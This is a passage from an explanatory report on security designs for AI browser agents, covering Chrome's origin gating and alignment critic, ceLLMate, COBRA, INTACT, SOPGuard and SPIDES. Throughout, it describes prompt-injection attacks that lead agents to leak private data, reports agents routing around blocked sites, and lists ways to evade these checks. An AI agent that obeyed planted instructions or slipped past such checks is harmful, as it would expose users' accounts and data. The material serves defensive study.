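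A gating function decides which origins go on the lists. When the planner tries to open a page from an unlisted origin, a separate model checks whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. Chrome adds the origin and opens the page only if that model approves. The same check applies when a page redirects the tab to a new origin. The planner may use pages the user has shared, but it can't add new origins without the gating function's approval.

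With the user's permission, Gemini in Chrome can draw on Gmail, Drive and Calendar as well as web pages, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026). A list of origins doesn't cover data that reaches the planner through a tool, so the design separately classifies each tool call as reading or writing and checks whether it suits the task.

### A second model with a veto

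Before Chrome carries out each action the planner proposes, another model built with Gemini, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action is what the user wanted. Google added the critic because a site's place on a list doesn't determine whether the user wanted a particular click there. The model that checks new sites is a variant of this critic.

The critic compares the proposed action with the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, never the page's unfiltered content. Parker doesn't list the metadata, but it presumably includes the type of action, the site and something about the target, such as a button's name. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and sends the planner feedback to use in a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

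Parker names two earlier designs as partial inspiration. In one, the dual-model pattern Willison described in 2023, one model has the tools and never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes the second model's results to the first under placeholder names, so the first can use them without reading them.

In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any untrusted content. Other software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each action against fixed rules.

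Chrome also isolates a model from the page, but that model, the critic, can only approve or refuse actions. The planner reads the page and chooses the action, whereas in both earlier designs the model that plans the task doesn't read the page. Chrome's design suits browsing because an agent often has to see a page before it can choose what to click. But it also means that Chrome relies on a model's judgment where CaMeL relies on rules.

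A hostile page could mislead Anthropic's automatic review through the screenshot. The critic's isolation avoids this weakness, but it also means the critic can't check the planner's interpretation of the page. If the planner proposes clicking "Continue", the critic can't see from the text above the button that clicking it starts a paid subscription. If the user has asked for a reply to an email, the critic can't check whether the email requested the information in the reply.

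An attacker may also reach the critic indirectly through the planner, which has read the page and writes part of what the critic judges, such as the text it wants to type. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic "directly". The feedback after a veto could also show a misled planner how to make the same action look more acceptable.

### Buying the ingredients for a lasagne

Parker's example of a task that needs several origins is collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Suppose a user asks Chrome to find the ingredients for a lasagne on a recipe site and add them to a basket at their usual grocer. Under the full design, the lists might look like this:

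| Origin | List | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe site | Read-only | Read the ingredients |
| Grocer | Read-writable | Search, choose products and fill the basket |
| Advertising company, in a frame on the grocer's page | Neither | Nothing, and the planner doesn't receive the frame |
| The user's webmail, in another tab | Neither | Nothing, unless the user shares the tab |

The planner reads the recipe, opens the grocer's site, searches for each ingredient and adds it to the basket. The critic compares each step with the request.

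Suppose the advertisement contains an instruction to open the user's mail and send it to the advertiser. The planner never receives the instruction, because Chrome leaves out the advertisement's frame. Even if it did, neither the webmail nor the advertiser's origin is on either list, so the gate should block the agent from opening the webmail, and the agent couldn't type anything on the advertiser's origin.

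This works because the advertisement has a different origin from the grocer's page. Many shops also build sponsored products into their own pages, and Chrome would treat the text of those listings as the shop's own.

A hostile review on the grocer's page is harder to stop. It has the same origin as the product description, which the agent needs to read, and the agent may click and type on that origin. If the review contains an instruction to post the user's delivery address in a public reply, the lists allow the agent to follow it, because every step takes place on a permitted site. The attacker can then read the address on the grocer's page.

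The critic would probably veto that reply, since posting a review has nothing to do with filling a basket. It would be much less likely to block an attack that uses a review to claim falsely that the cheap pasta sheets have been recalled and to recommend an expensive brand. The planner would propose adding the expensive sheets to the basket. That action fits the user's request for lasagne ingredients, and the critic would have no information about the review or the cheaper product.

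In that case the user loses a little money. The harm could be greater on a webmail site, where a hostile email shares an origin with all the user's private emails. An agent asked to answer mail needs the site to be read-writable, and the lists can't stop it from sending one person's message to another.

### When Chrome asks the user

For actions like sending mail, Chrome also relies on the user's confirmation.

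| Before the agent does this | How Chrome recognizes it |
|---|---|
| Opens a sensitive site, such as one for banking or personal medical information | A fixed list of sites |
| Signs in with a saved password | The request goes through Google Password Manager, which doesn't give the model the password |
| Buys something, pays, sends a message or does something else with serious consequences | Partly through models that classify actions |

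The first two confirmations are more dependable, because ordinary software can recognize a listed bank or a request to the password manager every time. For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", and he acknowledges edge cases. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google's later description for business customers, says more confidently that Chrome requires "explicit human approval before any high-stakes action is committed". Parker's version is safer to rely on, because a model can fail to recognize a payment button with an unusual name.

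At the grocer, the user might see one prompt to confirm signing in and another to confirm paying. If they were already signed in, they would see only the payment prompt. The kettle example had eight or more prompts, so the user is more likely to read these properly. The payment prompt also gives them a chance to notice the expensive pasta sheets.

The user can also follow the agent's steps in a work log and pause or stop the agent at any time. According to Berschadski, Chrome's History marks pages the agent opened in the background. These marks could help someone work out afterwards what went wrong.

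### Detection and testing

Chrome also runs a detector that checks every page the agent sees for planted instructions. The detector blocks actions based on content it classifies as a deliberate attack. It runs in parallel with the planner, which should save time but means the planner may already have read the attack when the detector finds it.

Parker acknowledges that it can't flag everything. He gives no figures for how many attacks it catches or how many harmless pages it flags, so it can't be compared with BrowseSafe-Guard or WARD. He also gives no success rate for the critic.

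Google tests the whole system against hostile websites that it generates in a sandbox. It starts with attacks from security researchers and uses language models to produce variations. It prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, through social media posts or advertisements, and those that could cause lasting harm, such as unauthorized payments or stolen passwords. When engineers change the agent, they can see whether the attack success rate has risen.

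Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries. The origin lists make such a breach easier to establish. If an agent types into a site that isn't on the read-writable list, the boundary has failed, regardless of how well the model should have resisted the attack.

### What Chrome has put into use

The first version of Agent Origin Sets was simpler than the design. It tracked only the read-writable list, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected people's tasks before adding more. Chrome therefore couldn't let the agent read the recipe site without also letting it type there, and it had no list of readable origins to decide which frames to hide. This is consistent with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's finding in early 2026 that Gemini read frames from other origins. The hostile advertisement would therefore have reached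 the planner, leaving the critic, the detector and the limits on where the agent could go and type to contain it.

The browser's part of the gate is in the public source code of Chromium (2025). Before the agent's tab opens a new page, the code runs these checks in order and stops at the first one that determines the outcome.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Has the user's company allowed or blocked the page? | Chrome opens or blocks it |
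| Is the page on Google's own list of allowed or blocked pages? | Chrome opens or blocks it |
| Does it have the same origin as the current page? | Chrome opens it |
| Is it on the list of sensitive sites? | Chrome asks the user, unless they have already agreed during the task |
| Has Chrome already allowed the origin for this task? | Chrome opens it |
| Is the origin new? | By default, Chrome opens it |

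The last row differs most from the design. Chromium has a setting that makes the browser check a new origin with Google's server or ask the user, but it is off by default in Chromium's code. A comment in the code describes a "dark launch" mode, in which Chrome queries the server but only logs the answer. That would let Google count how often the check would interrupt users before enforcing it.

Even with these defaults, the agent may still be limited in which sites it can open, because Google's server could check a site's relevance before sending the command to open it. By default, Chrome treats that command as permission for the origin. The missing check matters more when the agent clicks a link or a page redirects the tab, because the server may not have approved the destination. Google can also change these settings for groups of users without releasing a new version, so a particular person's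 Chrome may behave differently.

The gate covers the main page in a tab but not the frames inside it. The code has a setting for removing frames from screenshots, but only for a screenshot method that is off by default. The setting's default scope also differs from Parker's design, because it would remove frames from other sites whether or not they were relevant to the task.

Chrome checks the tab again before many actions. If the tab moves to another origin during the check, the action fails. This is stricter than the domain check in Claude's extension.

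When the relevance setting is on, Chrome asks what its code calls the web client whether to approve a new origin, rather than contacting the server itself. The web client is probably the Gemini page in the side panel. BragJack ran code in that page before Google's fix, and an attacker who found a new way to do so might be able to approve a new origin without asking the server.

### What the 2026 releases add

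Auto browse launched on January 28, 2026, as a preview for paying subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini* (2026). At the end of March, Google's release notes still described it as available only to some users outside companies. Google later announced that companies could turn it on for eligible employees. An undated help page, Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, still lists it as unavailable to managed users, but that note is probably out of date.

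The help page names three policies for controlling auto browse. One governs the whole feature, and the other two list addresses where the agent may or may not act. These two lists are probably the company lists that the code checks first. If so, an address that a company has explicitly allowed skips the other checks on opening a page, including the confirmation for sensitive sites. An administrator who adds a payroll site to the allowed list to save employees time would also remove the confirmation for that site.

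A company's block list is more reliable than the relevance check because a person chooses the sites and no model has to interpret the task. Companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can also apply their data-leak rules to the agent. For example, if an employee can't export a customer list, their agent shouldn't be able to either.

In the most recent of these accounts, an August 2026 article, Berschadski describes the critic as part of auto browse and says that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the task. The article doesn't mention hidden frames or separate lists for reading and writing. It says the limit stops a misled agent from "acting arbitrarily" on unrelated sites, which the read-writable list alone would do. Google may have added the read-only list since launch, but its public statements don't establish this.

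### Who decides what is relevant?

Even the full design depends on the gate selecting the right sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner wrote that it was unclear how Google determines relevance and how well that decision withstands malicious input. The post they were discussing partly answers this. In it, Parker explains that Google doesn't expose the gating function to untrusted web content. A hostile page therefore can't send input to the gate directly.

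But the planner proposes the origins after reading the page, so the page may influence which ones it proposes. The gate must then judge whether a site is plausible for the task without access to the planner's reasons for proposing it. This may be fairly easy for a narrow request, such as buying from a named grocer. For a broad request such as "find me the cheapest flight", almost any travel site is relevant, including one an attacker has just set up.

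The same problem arises in shopping. Google's *The new era of browsing* says auto browse can apply discount codes, so a coupon site could be relevant to the lasagne task. An attacker could run such a site and mention it in a review on the grocer's page. If Chrome listed the site as read-only, the agent could collect a code there but couldn't fill in its forms. If Chrome had only the read-writable list, approving the site would also let the agent type the user's email address into a form offering a bigger discount.

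## Can rules outside the model govern clicks and the movement of data between sites?

Chrome's lists of origins limit where its agent may click, but not what those clicks do. On a webmail site, a click at the same coordinates might open a menu one moment and press "Delete" the next. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that allows clicks only at (246, 1023), which would be useless because what is at that position depends on the site, the state of the page and the size of the screen.

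Restricting an agent's tools is not much better. In one real attack, a GitHub issue contained instructions for OpenAI's Operator agent to collect the user's private email address from Hacker News. When Meng and colleagues blocked a test agent from opening Hacker News directly, the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

### Checking the request instead of the click

The ceLLMate system checks the requests a browser sends rather than the agent's clicks. Deleting an email or placing an order changes something on the website's server, so the browser has to send the server a request, usually over HTTP, the protocol for fetching pages and submitting data. A request is much easier to interpret than a click. On GitLab, where programmers store and manage code, submitting data to a particular settings address adds a key that gives its holder access to the user's code. The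 request is the same whether the agent clicked a button, pressed Enter or found the page through a search engine.

ceLLMate interprets requests using an agent sitemap, a file that lists a site's security-relevant requests with a name and description for each. Meng and colleagues expect the site's own developers to write it. The developers, or another trusted party such as a company's administrator, then write policies that allow or refuse the named operations. In the paper's Amazon example, GET requests fetch data and POST requests submit data.

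| Request | Name in the sitemap | Example policy |
|---|---|---|
| GET the cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST a change to the cart | UpdateCart | Allow |
| POST an order | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is at most $50 |

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy what's in their Amazon cart if the total is under $50. A model works out which sites the task needs, then chooses the smallest sufficient set of policies for each site and fills in values such as the $50. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the powers its task requires. The model receives the user's request and the policy descriptions but no web content, so a hostile page can't influence its choice. The user confirms the policies in a dialog, and they stay fixed until the user changes them. If the request doesn't name a site, ceLLMate grants no access.

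The $50 limit takes extra work to enforce because Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total. ceLLMate reads the total from the checkout page and stores it, since that page is gone by the time the browser sends the order. If the agent changes a quantity and immediately checks out, the stored total may be wrong, so a small program between the agent and the browser slows down rapid actions. The limit also wouldn't prevent two orders of $49 each unless the policy counted orders as well.

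### How well ceLLMate worked

Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate as a Chrome extension that works with any agent. They tested it on two GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one, using the attacks in WASP, a benchmark of planted instructions. To simulate an agent that the attacker fully controlled, they wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out the attackers' goals, such as deleting projects, adding keys and stealing access tokens, rather than trying to mislead a model. ceLLMate had granted permission only to read and write issues, and it blocked all 12 attacks.

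This is better evidence than a low attack success rate against a particular model, because rewording the planted text wouldn't change the result. But all 12 attacks needed an operation that the policy excluded. Commenting was allowed, so ceLLMate would not have stopped an attacker who wanted the agent to post a secret in an issue comment.

Without the extension, a series of 11 page navigations took 13.93 seconds. The extension made the series 7.25% slower with a sitemap of 100 entries and 15% slower with 300, a total delay of one or two seconds. Much of that delay would go unnoticed while an agent waits for its model to respond.

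The team also tested whether models could choose the right policies, using 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. The table gives the share of tasks for which each model chose exactly the right set of policies. The last column covers 32 shopping tasks in which the model also had to fill in values, such as a price limit.

| Model | Shopping | Travel | Code hosting | Shopping, policies and values |
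|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 97.2% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.3% | 100% | 95.8% | 96.9% |

These models are about a year old, and current ones would probably do better. Some of the mistakes would only have stopped the task. For example, one model granted permission to create a list but not to rename it. Other mistakes gave the agent too much power. One model, asked to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist, chose permission to add items to the shopping cart. The user could catch this in the confirmation dialog, but only by reading it closely.

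### Who will describe the websites?

ceLLMate is only as good as its sitemaps. If one is incomplete or wrong, the user is left with whatever protection the browser and the model already provided. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, measured how much this matters with COBRA, a system that uses a modified version of ceLLMate's request checker.

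COBRA was tested against 21 WASP attacks. When it was given only the sites the agent needed, it blocked the five attacks that contacted another site, but all 14 that used an unauthorized operation on a permitted site succeeded. With sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit, it blocked all 19. The remaining two attacks used permitted requests and differed from legitimate ones only in the meaning of the text, so a fixed rule about requests can't distinguish them.

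Few sites publish such sitemaps, so Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler that explores a site and drafts one. Without human corrections, the drafts included every operation needed for 18 of 25 general web tasks and 18 of 26 Reddit tasks. Someone still has to check the drafts and update them when the site changes. The site's owner is best placed to do this, but an owner who earns money by showing advertisements to people may not want to make the site easier for agents to use. Meng and colleagues are more hopeful because developers already maintain other files that guide crawlers and restrict scripts.

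COBRA also addresses a weakness in granting permissions for a whole task. If a user asks an agent to accept a meeting when their calendar is free and decline it otherwise, ceLLMate would have to allow both operations throughout the task. COBRA writes a plan with both branches before it reads any page, and allows each operation only in its own branch. In its developers' benchmark, COBRA blocked all 199 attack tests. But a plan written in advance works poorly when something unexpected happens. On 361 general computer tasks, COBRA completed 38.8% with Claude Sonnet 5 doing both the planning and the page reading, while an ordinary agent loop with the same model completed 51.0%.

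### Judging an element by what it is and who wrote it

INTACT, the system in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026), takes its information about a page from the browser, so it doesn't rely on websites to write descriptions for agents. It records what each element of the page can do and who wrote it. What an element can do follows mostly from the rules of HTML. A link can open another page and a form can send data, but a paragraph can do neither, whatever text it contains.

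It is harder to find out who created an element on a page. When an advertiser's script writes a button directly into a shop's page, the browser treats the button as the shop's own. INTACT therefore tracks which script created or changed each element as the page loads. On 1,270 real home pages, the browser's ordinary records missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed. Chrome's plan to hide frames from unrelated origins has a similar limit. It wouldn't hide an advertisement written straight into the page, because that advertisement isn't in a frame.

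INTACT then gives the model one element at a time, with the user's request and a list of the operations chosen so far, but without the text of any other element. Suppose a page contains a note instructing AI agents to click the "Buy" button. When the model is given the note, it can only propose clicking the note, and INTACT blocks that click because a note isn't clickable. When the model is given the button, it no longer has the note's text. INTACT also asks the user before acting on any element that a third party wrote.

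To test this, Iqbal inserted attacks into 1,091 of the pages and told the model to obey planted instructions. A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of them. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led the model to propose a step, and none of those steps could happen without the user's consent. Nearly all the proposed steps involved the attacker's own buttons or text fields. In 546 of the attacks, the attacker used a field to request data from elsewhere on the page. The conventional planner copied the data in 345 of these attacks, and INTACT never did.

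In the same 1,091 tasks without an attack, INTACT would have asked the user for consent in only 112, and about half of those involved cookie banners.

Speed is a bigger problem. Planning took a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner, because INTACT made about 55 model calls instead of one. Iqbal estimates that making calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but he hasn't built that version. The model also can't compare values in different elements, so it couldn't pick the cheapest kettle from a list.

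He reports that isolation reduced functionality on 3.7% of tasks. That figure is probably too low, because a model judged the plans without anyone carrying them out, and its results were inconclusive for about a third of them.

INTACT also treats everything a site delivers as trusted. A hostile Reddit comment comes from Reddit's server, so INTACT would treat a link in it as Reddit's and could click it without asking. Its design covers planning on only one page at a time, so it doesn't address attacks like the one Brave demonstrated, which lead an agent from Reddit to Gmail. INTACT also doesn't determine whether a request amounts to a purchase. ceLLMate's sitemap could supply that information, so the two systems would complement each other.

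### How often do agents carry data between sites?

ceLLMate checks each request without knowing where its contents came from. If a task requires the user's insurance site and GitHub, an agent could read a claim number on the first and post it on the second using only permitted requests.

Wang and colleagues used SOPBench, published in June 2026, to measure how often agents make such transfers. They call the page the data comes from the "source" and the page it is written to the "sink". In most tests, the user first asks the agent to do a harmless task that involves private information on the source page. The user then asks for a harmless task on the sink page, such as replying to a comment, but an attacker has planted an instruction there to include the private information. The agent can comply because the information is still in its interaction history.

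The benchmark has ten categories of source: shopping, banking, airlines, email, calendars, messages, recruitment records, documents, insurance and pharmacies. The five sinks imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. A model generated most of the pages, so the tests exposed no real person's data.

The team tested Comet, Atlas and three other agents: the older research systems VisualWebArena and SeeAct, and the open-source browser BrowserOS. For those three, it ran each of the 50 source-sink combinations 100 times with each model. It used both handwritten attacks, called heuristic, and optimized ones, which a model repeatedly rewrote after seeing how the agent responded. The table shows how often BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked data from the insurance pages.

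| Sink | Heuristic attack | Optimized attack |
|---|---|---|
| X | 46% | 78% |
| Discord | 39% | 68% |
| GitHub | 57% | 63% |
| Reddit | 7% | 53% |
| Google Forms | 100% | 100% |

The forms may have been the easiest sink because a form's owner controls the whole page and forms are meant to collect details. On Reddit, the handwritten attack seldom worked, but a rewritten version succeeded more than half the time.

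The team had to run Comet and Atlas by hand, so they tried each combination only three times per model and used only heuristic attacks. Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination. The published counts total 99 leaks in 150 runs for Atlas with GPT-5.5, and 92 in 150 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is enough to show that the problem isn't confined to research systems, but not to rank the two products.

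These rates leave out some leaks, because Wang and colleagues counted a run only if the data written to the sink exactly matched what the attacker had requested. Even a claim number with one digit missing didn't count. But the attackers had an easier job than most, because they wrote their text for a particular page and placed it where the agent would look to complete its task. That probably explains much of the gap between these results and GPT-5.5's much lower rate against unrevised text in Perplexity's tests.

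BrowserOS also leaked data without an attacker. The team embedded a source page in the sink page as a frame, then asked the agent to summarize the whole page and write the summary in a text box on it. The summary included the frame's private data every time, with all three models tested. The agent arguably did what the user asked, but the user might not have realized that part of the page came from another site. The team observed no leaks when BrowserOS visited clean source and sink pages one after the other, so having the data in the agent's history was not enough to cause a leak in these tests.

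Detectors did not solve the problem. On SOPBench's sink pages, the original BrowseSafe detector missed 41% to 64% of the attacks, depending on the sink. WARD missed at most 2%, but it flagged 26% to 47% of clean pages, a much higher rate than in its developers' own tests. No detector of planted instructions could have prevented the leaks from frames, because those pages contained none.

### Giving data an origin label

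SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, applies the idea behind the same-origin policy to the agent's data. Suppose a user asks the agent how much they owe on a medical claim. The insurer's page lists claim HX-2071, a bill of $240 and a payment of $190. The user then opens GitHub and asks the agent to reply to a comment about a software bug. The comment contains a planted instruction to include the user's claim details in the reply.

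First, SOPGuard labels what the agent reads. When BrowserOS reads the insurer's page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the insurer's origin. It later does the same for the GitHub page.

Next, the labels have to follow the data through the model's output. The model responds that the user owes $50, a figure that appears nowhere on the insurer's page. After each response, SOPGuard prompts the model to list the new pieces of data in it and the stored items used to produce them. The $50 came from the bill and the payment, so it gets the insurer's label. Data that draws on several items gets all of their labels.

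When the agent is about to type its reply on GitHub, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with the page's origin. If any label differs, it stops the agent and shows the user both origins, with buttons to approve or deny the transfer.

| Text the agent wants to post on GitHub | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, we'll look into it" | None | The agent types it |
| A summary of the bug report | GitHub | The agent types it |
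| "HX-2071" | Insurer | SOPGuard asks the user |
| "$50" | Insurer | SOPGuard asks the user |
| The bug summary with the claim number added | GitHub and insurer | SOPGuard asks the user |

SOPGuard cut the violation rate on SOPBench to zero, both with planted instructions and with frames. To test whether it made the agent less useful, the team ran BrowserOS with and without it on four sets of tasks, five times each, using three models. No difference in task success was statistically significant, and the largest drop was 0.8 percentage points. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer with SOPGuard. The extra model calls also cost money, but the team did not report how much.

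The figure of zero depends on the model labelling its own output correctly. Labels from GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 overlapped with those of human annotators by at least 95.5% on average, even when the data came from ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate. If a model wrongly gave the claim number GitHub's label, SOPGuard would let the agent post it.

An attacker can try to cause that mistake. Wang and colleagues wrote planted text that asked for the private data and tried to persuade the model that the data came from the sink page. The optimized version raised the violation rate slightly and needed many more attempts. SOPGuard is therefore only partly a rule outside the model, because ordinary software compares the labels but a model that has read the attacker's page assigns many of them.

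### Too many warnings, or too few

SOPGuard could avoid relying on the model by giving every new piece of text the labels of all the pages in the agent's history. That would be safer, but after one visit to the insurer's site, even "Thanks, we'll look into it" would trigger a warning on GitHub. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of labelling and found it consistently inaccurate. Trail of Bits' proposal to track the origins in a conversation has the same drawback.

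Even when its labels are accurate, SOPGuard warns about transfers the user wants. If someone asks the agent to send a friend their shipping address from a shop's website, SOPGuard prompts them to approve what they just requested. The pop-up names both sites, which is more informative than a request for permission to click, but people who see many approval prompts gradually stop reading them.

Approval prompts may be fairly rare in practice. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested SOPGuard on 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which required moving information between sites. It issued an average of 0.22 approval prompts per completed task. This is a more useful test than SOPBench, which they say has no harmless tasks that require such transfers.

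SOPGuard also let many attacks through. In the test, whenever planted instructions reached the model, the researchers replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the 56 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. These rates measure how often SOPGuard would fail to stop an attack if the model offered no resistance, not how often a real model would be fooled.

Most of these attacks didn't break any rule about origins. If the insurer's website had a public forum, the agent could post the claim number there, because the number and the forum would have the same label. An agent could also delete an account or place an order without copying any text between sites. Neither the same-origin policy nor SOPGuard was meant to prevent these actions.

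SPIDES uses finer labels. The site's operator marks parts of each page as trusted or untrusted and lists which origins may receive private parts. SPIDES replaces untrusted and private text with placeholders in the main model's input, much as in Willison's dual-model pattern. The model can request the hidden text, but once it has received any untrusted text, the user must approve every click on a site where they may have an account.

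SPIDES blocked all the attacks and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. It asked for approval 1.84 times per completed task, about eight times as often as SOPGuard. The security result also assumes a user who can always tell a safe request from a dangerous one, unlike most testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code.

Like ceLLMate, SPIDES needs websites to add information for agents. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that sites already provide, but many sites provide it poorly. Because SPIDES identifies recipients mainly by origin, it can't always distinguish two people on the same webmail site. Chrome's lists have the same weakness.

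### Ways around the checkpoint

SOPGuard works only if data passes through the tools it monitors. It checks tools that enter text in a page, such as BrowserOS's "fill" and "type_at". An agent that can also run JavaScript might write to the page or send a request without using these tools. An agent that presses keys through the debugger could copy and paste text with keyboard shortcuts, and the commands to the browser would contain only the names of the keys, not the text. Data can also be carried in an address the agent opens. The attacks Wang and colleagues designed against SOPGuard targeted its labels, not these routes.

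SPIDES deals with some of them by checking navigation and key presses as well as typing. It always blocks tools that run code, because nobody can predict what the code will do. That rule would block Claude in Chrome's JavaScript tool.

ceLLMate is harder to avoid because it checks requests as they leave the browser. It doesn't matter whether the agent typed a comment, pasted it or used a script, since the browser still has to send it to the server. One exception is WebSocket traffic, which many sites use for live updates. Its messages are often in formats that only the site's own software can interpret, and ceLLMate doesn't check them.

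Meng and colleagues also assume that the agent can't use developer tools and that no other extension interferes with requests. These assumptions are hard to make for Comet and Claude in Chrome, whose extensions have the debugger permission. If an attacker exploited a flaw in such an extension to pass a login cookie to a program outside the browser, that program could contact the user's bank without ceLLMate detecting the request.

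A browser maker could avoid part of this problem by building the check into the browser, where extensions would have less chance to interfere. Meng and colleagues consider this the strongest option, but they chose an extension because people can install one without waiting for the browser maker.

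## Should the agent work in the user's own logged-in browser?

Checks on clicks, requests and text restrict what a misled agent can do. A user can also limit what the agent can reach by running it in a browser that has access to few or none of their accounts. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) points out that an everyday browser gives an agent access to saved credentials, email accounts and calendars.

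### Five places to run an agent

Each browser profile has its own cookies, history and extensions, but most people use a single profile for everything. An agent can work in that profile, in a separate one kept for it, or in a logged-out session. It can also use a new browser, perhaps inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on the real one), or a browser on the AI vendor's servers. The table shows what a misled agent could typically reach in each place.

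| Placement | Logins | Files on the computer | The user's extensions | Internal networks | What the agent can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday profile | All of them | Depends on the agent's tools | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Separate profile | Only those made there | Depends on the agent's tools | Only those installed there | Yes | Use accounts nobody has signed in to there |
| Logged-out session | None at first | Depends on the agent's tools | Depends on the browser | Yes | Read mail, manage accounts |
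| New local browser or virtual machine | None at first | Browser: depends on the agent's tools. Virtual machine: usually only shared folders | No | Usually | The same, until someone signs in |
| Vendor's server | Only those made there | Only files the user sends | No | Usually not | Use internal sites, or sites that block remote browsers |

A separate browser profile doesn't restrict the agent's access to local files or the local network. If the agent is a program on the user's computer, it may be able to read the same documents whichever profile it controls. The agent also doesn't need the user's cookies to open an office wiki or a home router that accepts any device on the network without a login.

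Separating extensions protects the agent as well as the user. BragJack's extension had to run in the same browser as the assistant it attacked, so it would have had trouble reaching an agent in another profile. Separation does not protect against attacks like ThisBash, which reached the agent through the user's Claude account.

### Atlas's two modes and their replacements

ChatGPT Atlas let users choose between two of these placements. In logged-in mode, the agent could use any site where the user was already signed in. In logged-out mode, it used no existing cookies and needed the user's specific approval to sign in to an account, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. OpenAI also barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions and opening the computer's file system. On certain sensitive sites, such as bank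 sites, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner noted that the browser saved the user's choice of mode, so a user who switched to logged-in mode for one task had to remember to switch back.

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 and set August 9, 2026 as its closing date, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*. OpenAI now offers three ways for an agent to use the web, each with the agent working in a different place.

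The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser with its own cookies. It doesn't use the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, so it works much like a separate profile. The user can sign in to sites there, and ChatGPT can start downloads, which the agent in Atlas can't do.

Another is the cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user turns off their own. It doesn't use the tabs, saved passwords, cookies or extensions on the user's device, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

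The third is an extension that works in the user's own Chrome. It requests the debugger permission and permission to read browsing history from all the user's signed-in devices. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the extension for sites that need an existing login and advises trying the built-in browser first for public pages. ChatGPT asks before each use of the history, and users can't give lasting approval.

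### OpenClaw's managed profile and the user's Chrome

OpenClaw, an agent people can direct from messaging apps such as Telegram, also offers three choices, named "openclaw", "user" and "chrome" in its *Browser profiles*.

OpenClaw's default, "openclaw", is a managed browser with its own data directory. OpenClaw starts it for the agent and tells users that it is "not your daily driver". If nobody signs in to any sites there, the agent sees what a logged-out visitor would see.

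With "user", the agent attaches to the user's open Chrome browser through Google's Chrome DevTools MCP server and gets access to its tabs and logins. Someone has to be at the computer to approve Chrome's connection dialog. OpenClaw's *Multi-profile and existing-session attach* describes this as riskier than using the managed browser.

The "chrome" option uses an extension with the debugger permission, so it works when nobody is at the desk to approve a dialog. OpenClaw lets the agent see and control only the tabs in one tab group. The user can drag a tab into the group to share it or drag it out to revoke access. OpenClaw's *Chrome extension* describes this access as narrower than "user", which exposes the whole signed-in browser.

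The tab group restricts which open pages the agent can see more than which accounts it can reach. The agent can open new tabs, which join the group automatically and presumably share the profile's cookies. An agent that can't see the user's open Gmail tab could therefore open Gmail in a new one. A user at their desk might notice this, but people choose this option partly because they are away from their desk.

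### What an empty profile does to debugger access

The managed browser and the user's Chrome accept many of the same CDP commands, but the results depend on what the profile contains. The command that returns every cookie is dangerous in an everyday profile because some of those cookies give access to the user's accounts. An empty profile has no such cookies and no logged-in mailbox from which to send a message.

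An empty profile doesn't protect private data that reaches the model another way. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT tracks a package using details from a connected email account and a tracking website. The cloud browser may hold no logins, but the conversation contains text from the user's mail. A hostile tracking page could try to make the agent enter that text in a form. Someone who wants an isolated browser for a risky task should also disconnect the apps that the task doesn't need.

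Signing in to an account in the separate browser restores the risk for that account only. But OpenAI's cloud browser keeps each login for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so after some months of varied tasks, it may be logged in to many of the accounts it was meant to keep away from the agent.

### Who holds the session in a remote browser?

With a remote browser, the user logs in on a computer that belongs to someone else. Until August 25, 2026, OpenAI's cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The user now types the password into a special form. A separate model first checks the request for signs of phishing, and the password goes directly to the remote browser without reaching the model that does the task.

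This protects the password but not the session that follows. The site's cookie stays in the remote browser, and Notebookcheck points out that it can open the account without the password or the second factor. When OpenAI closed Atlas, it told users in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* to treat exported cookie and session files as sensitive data.

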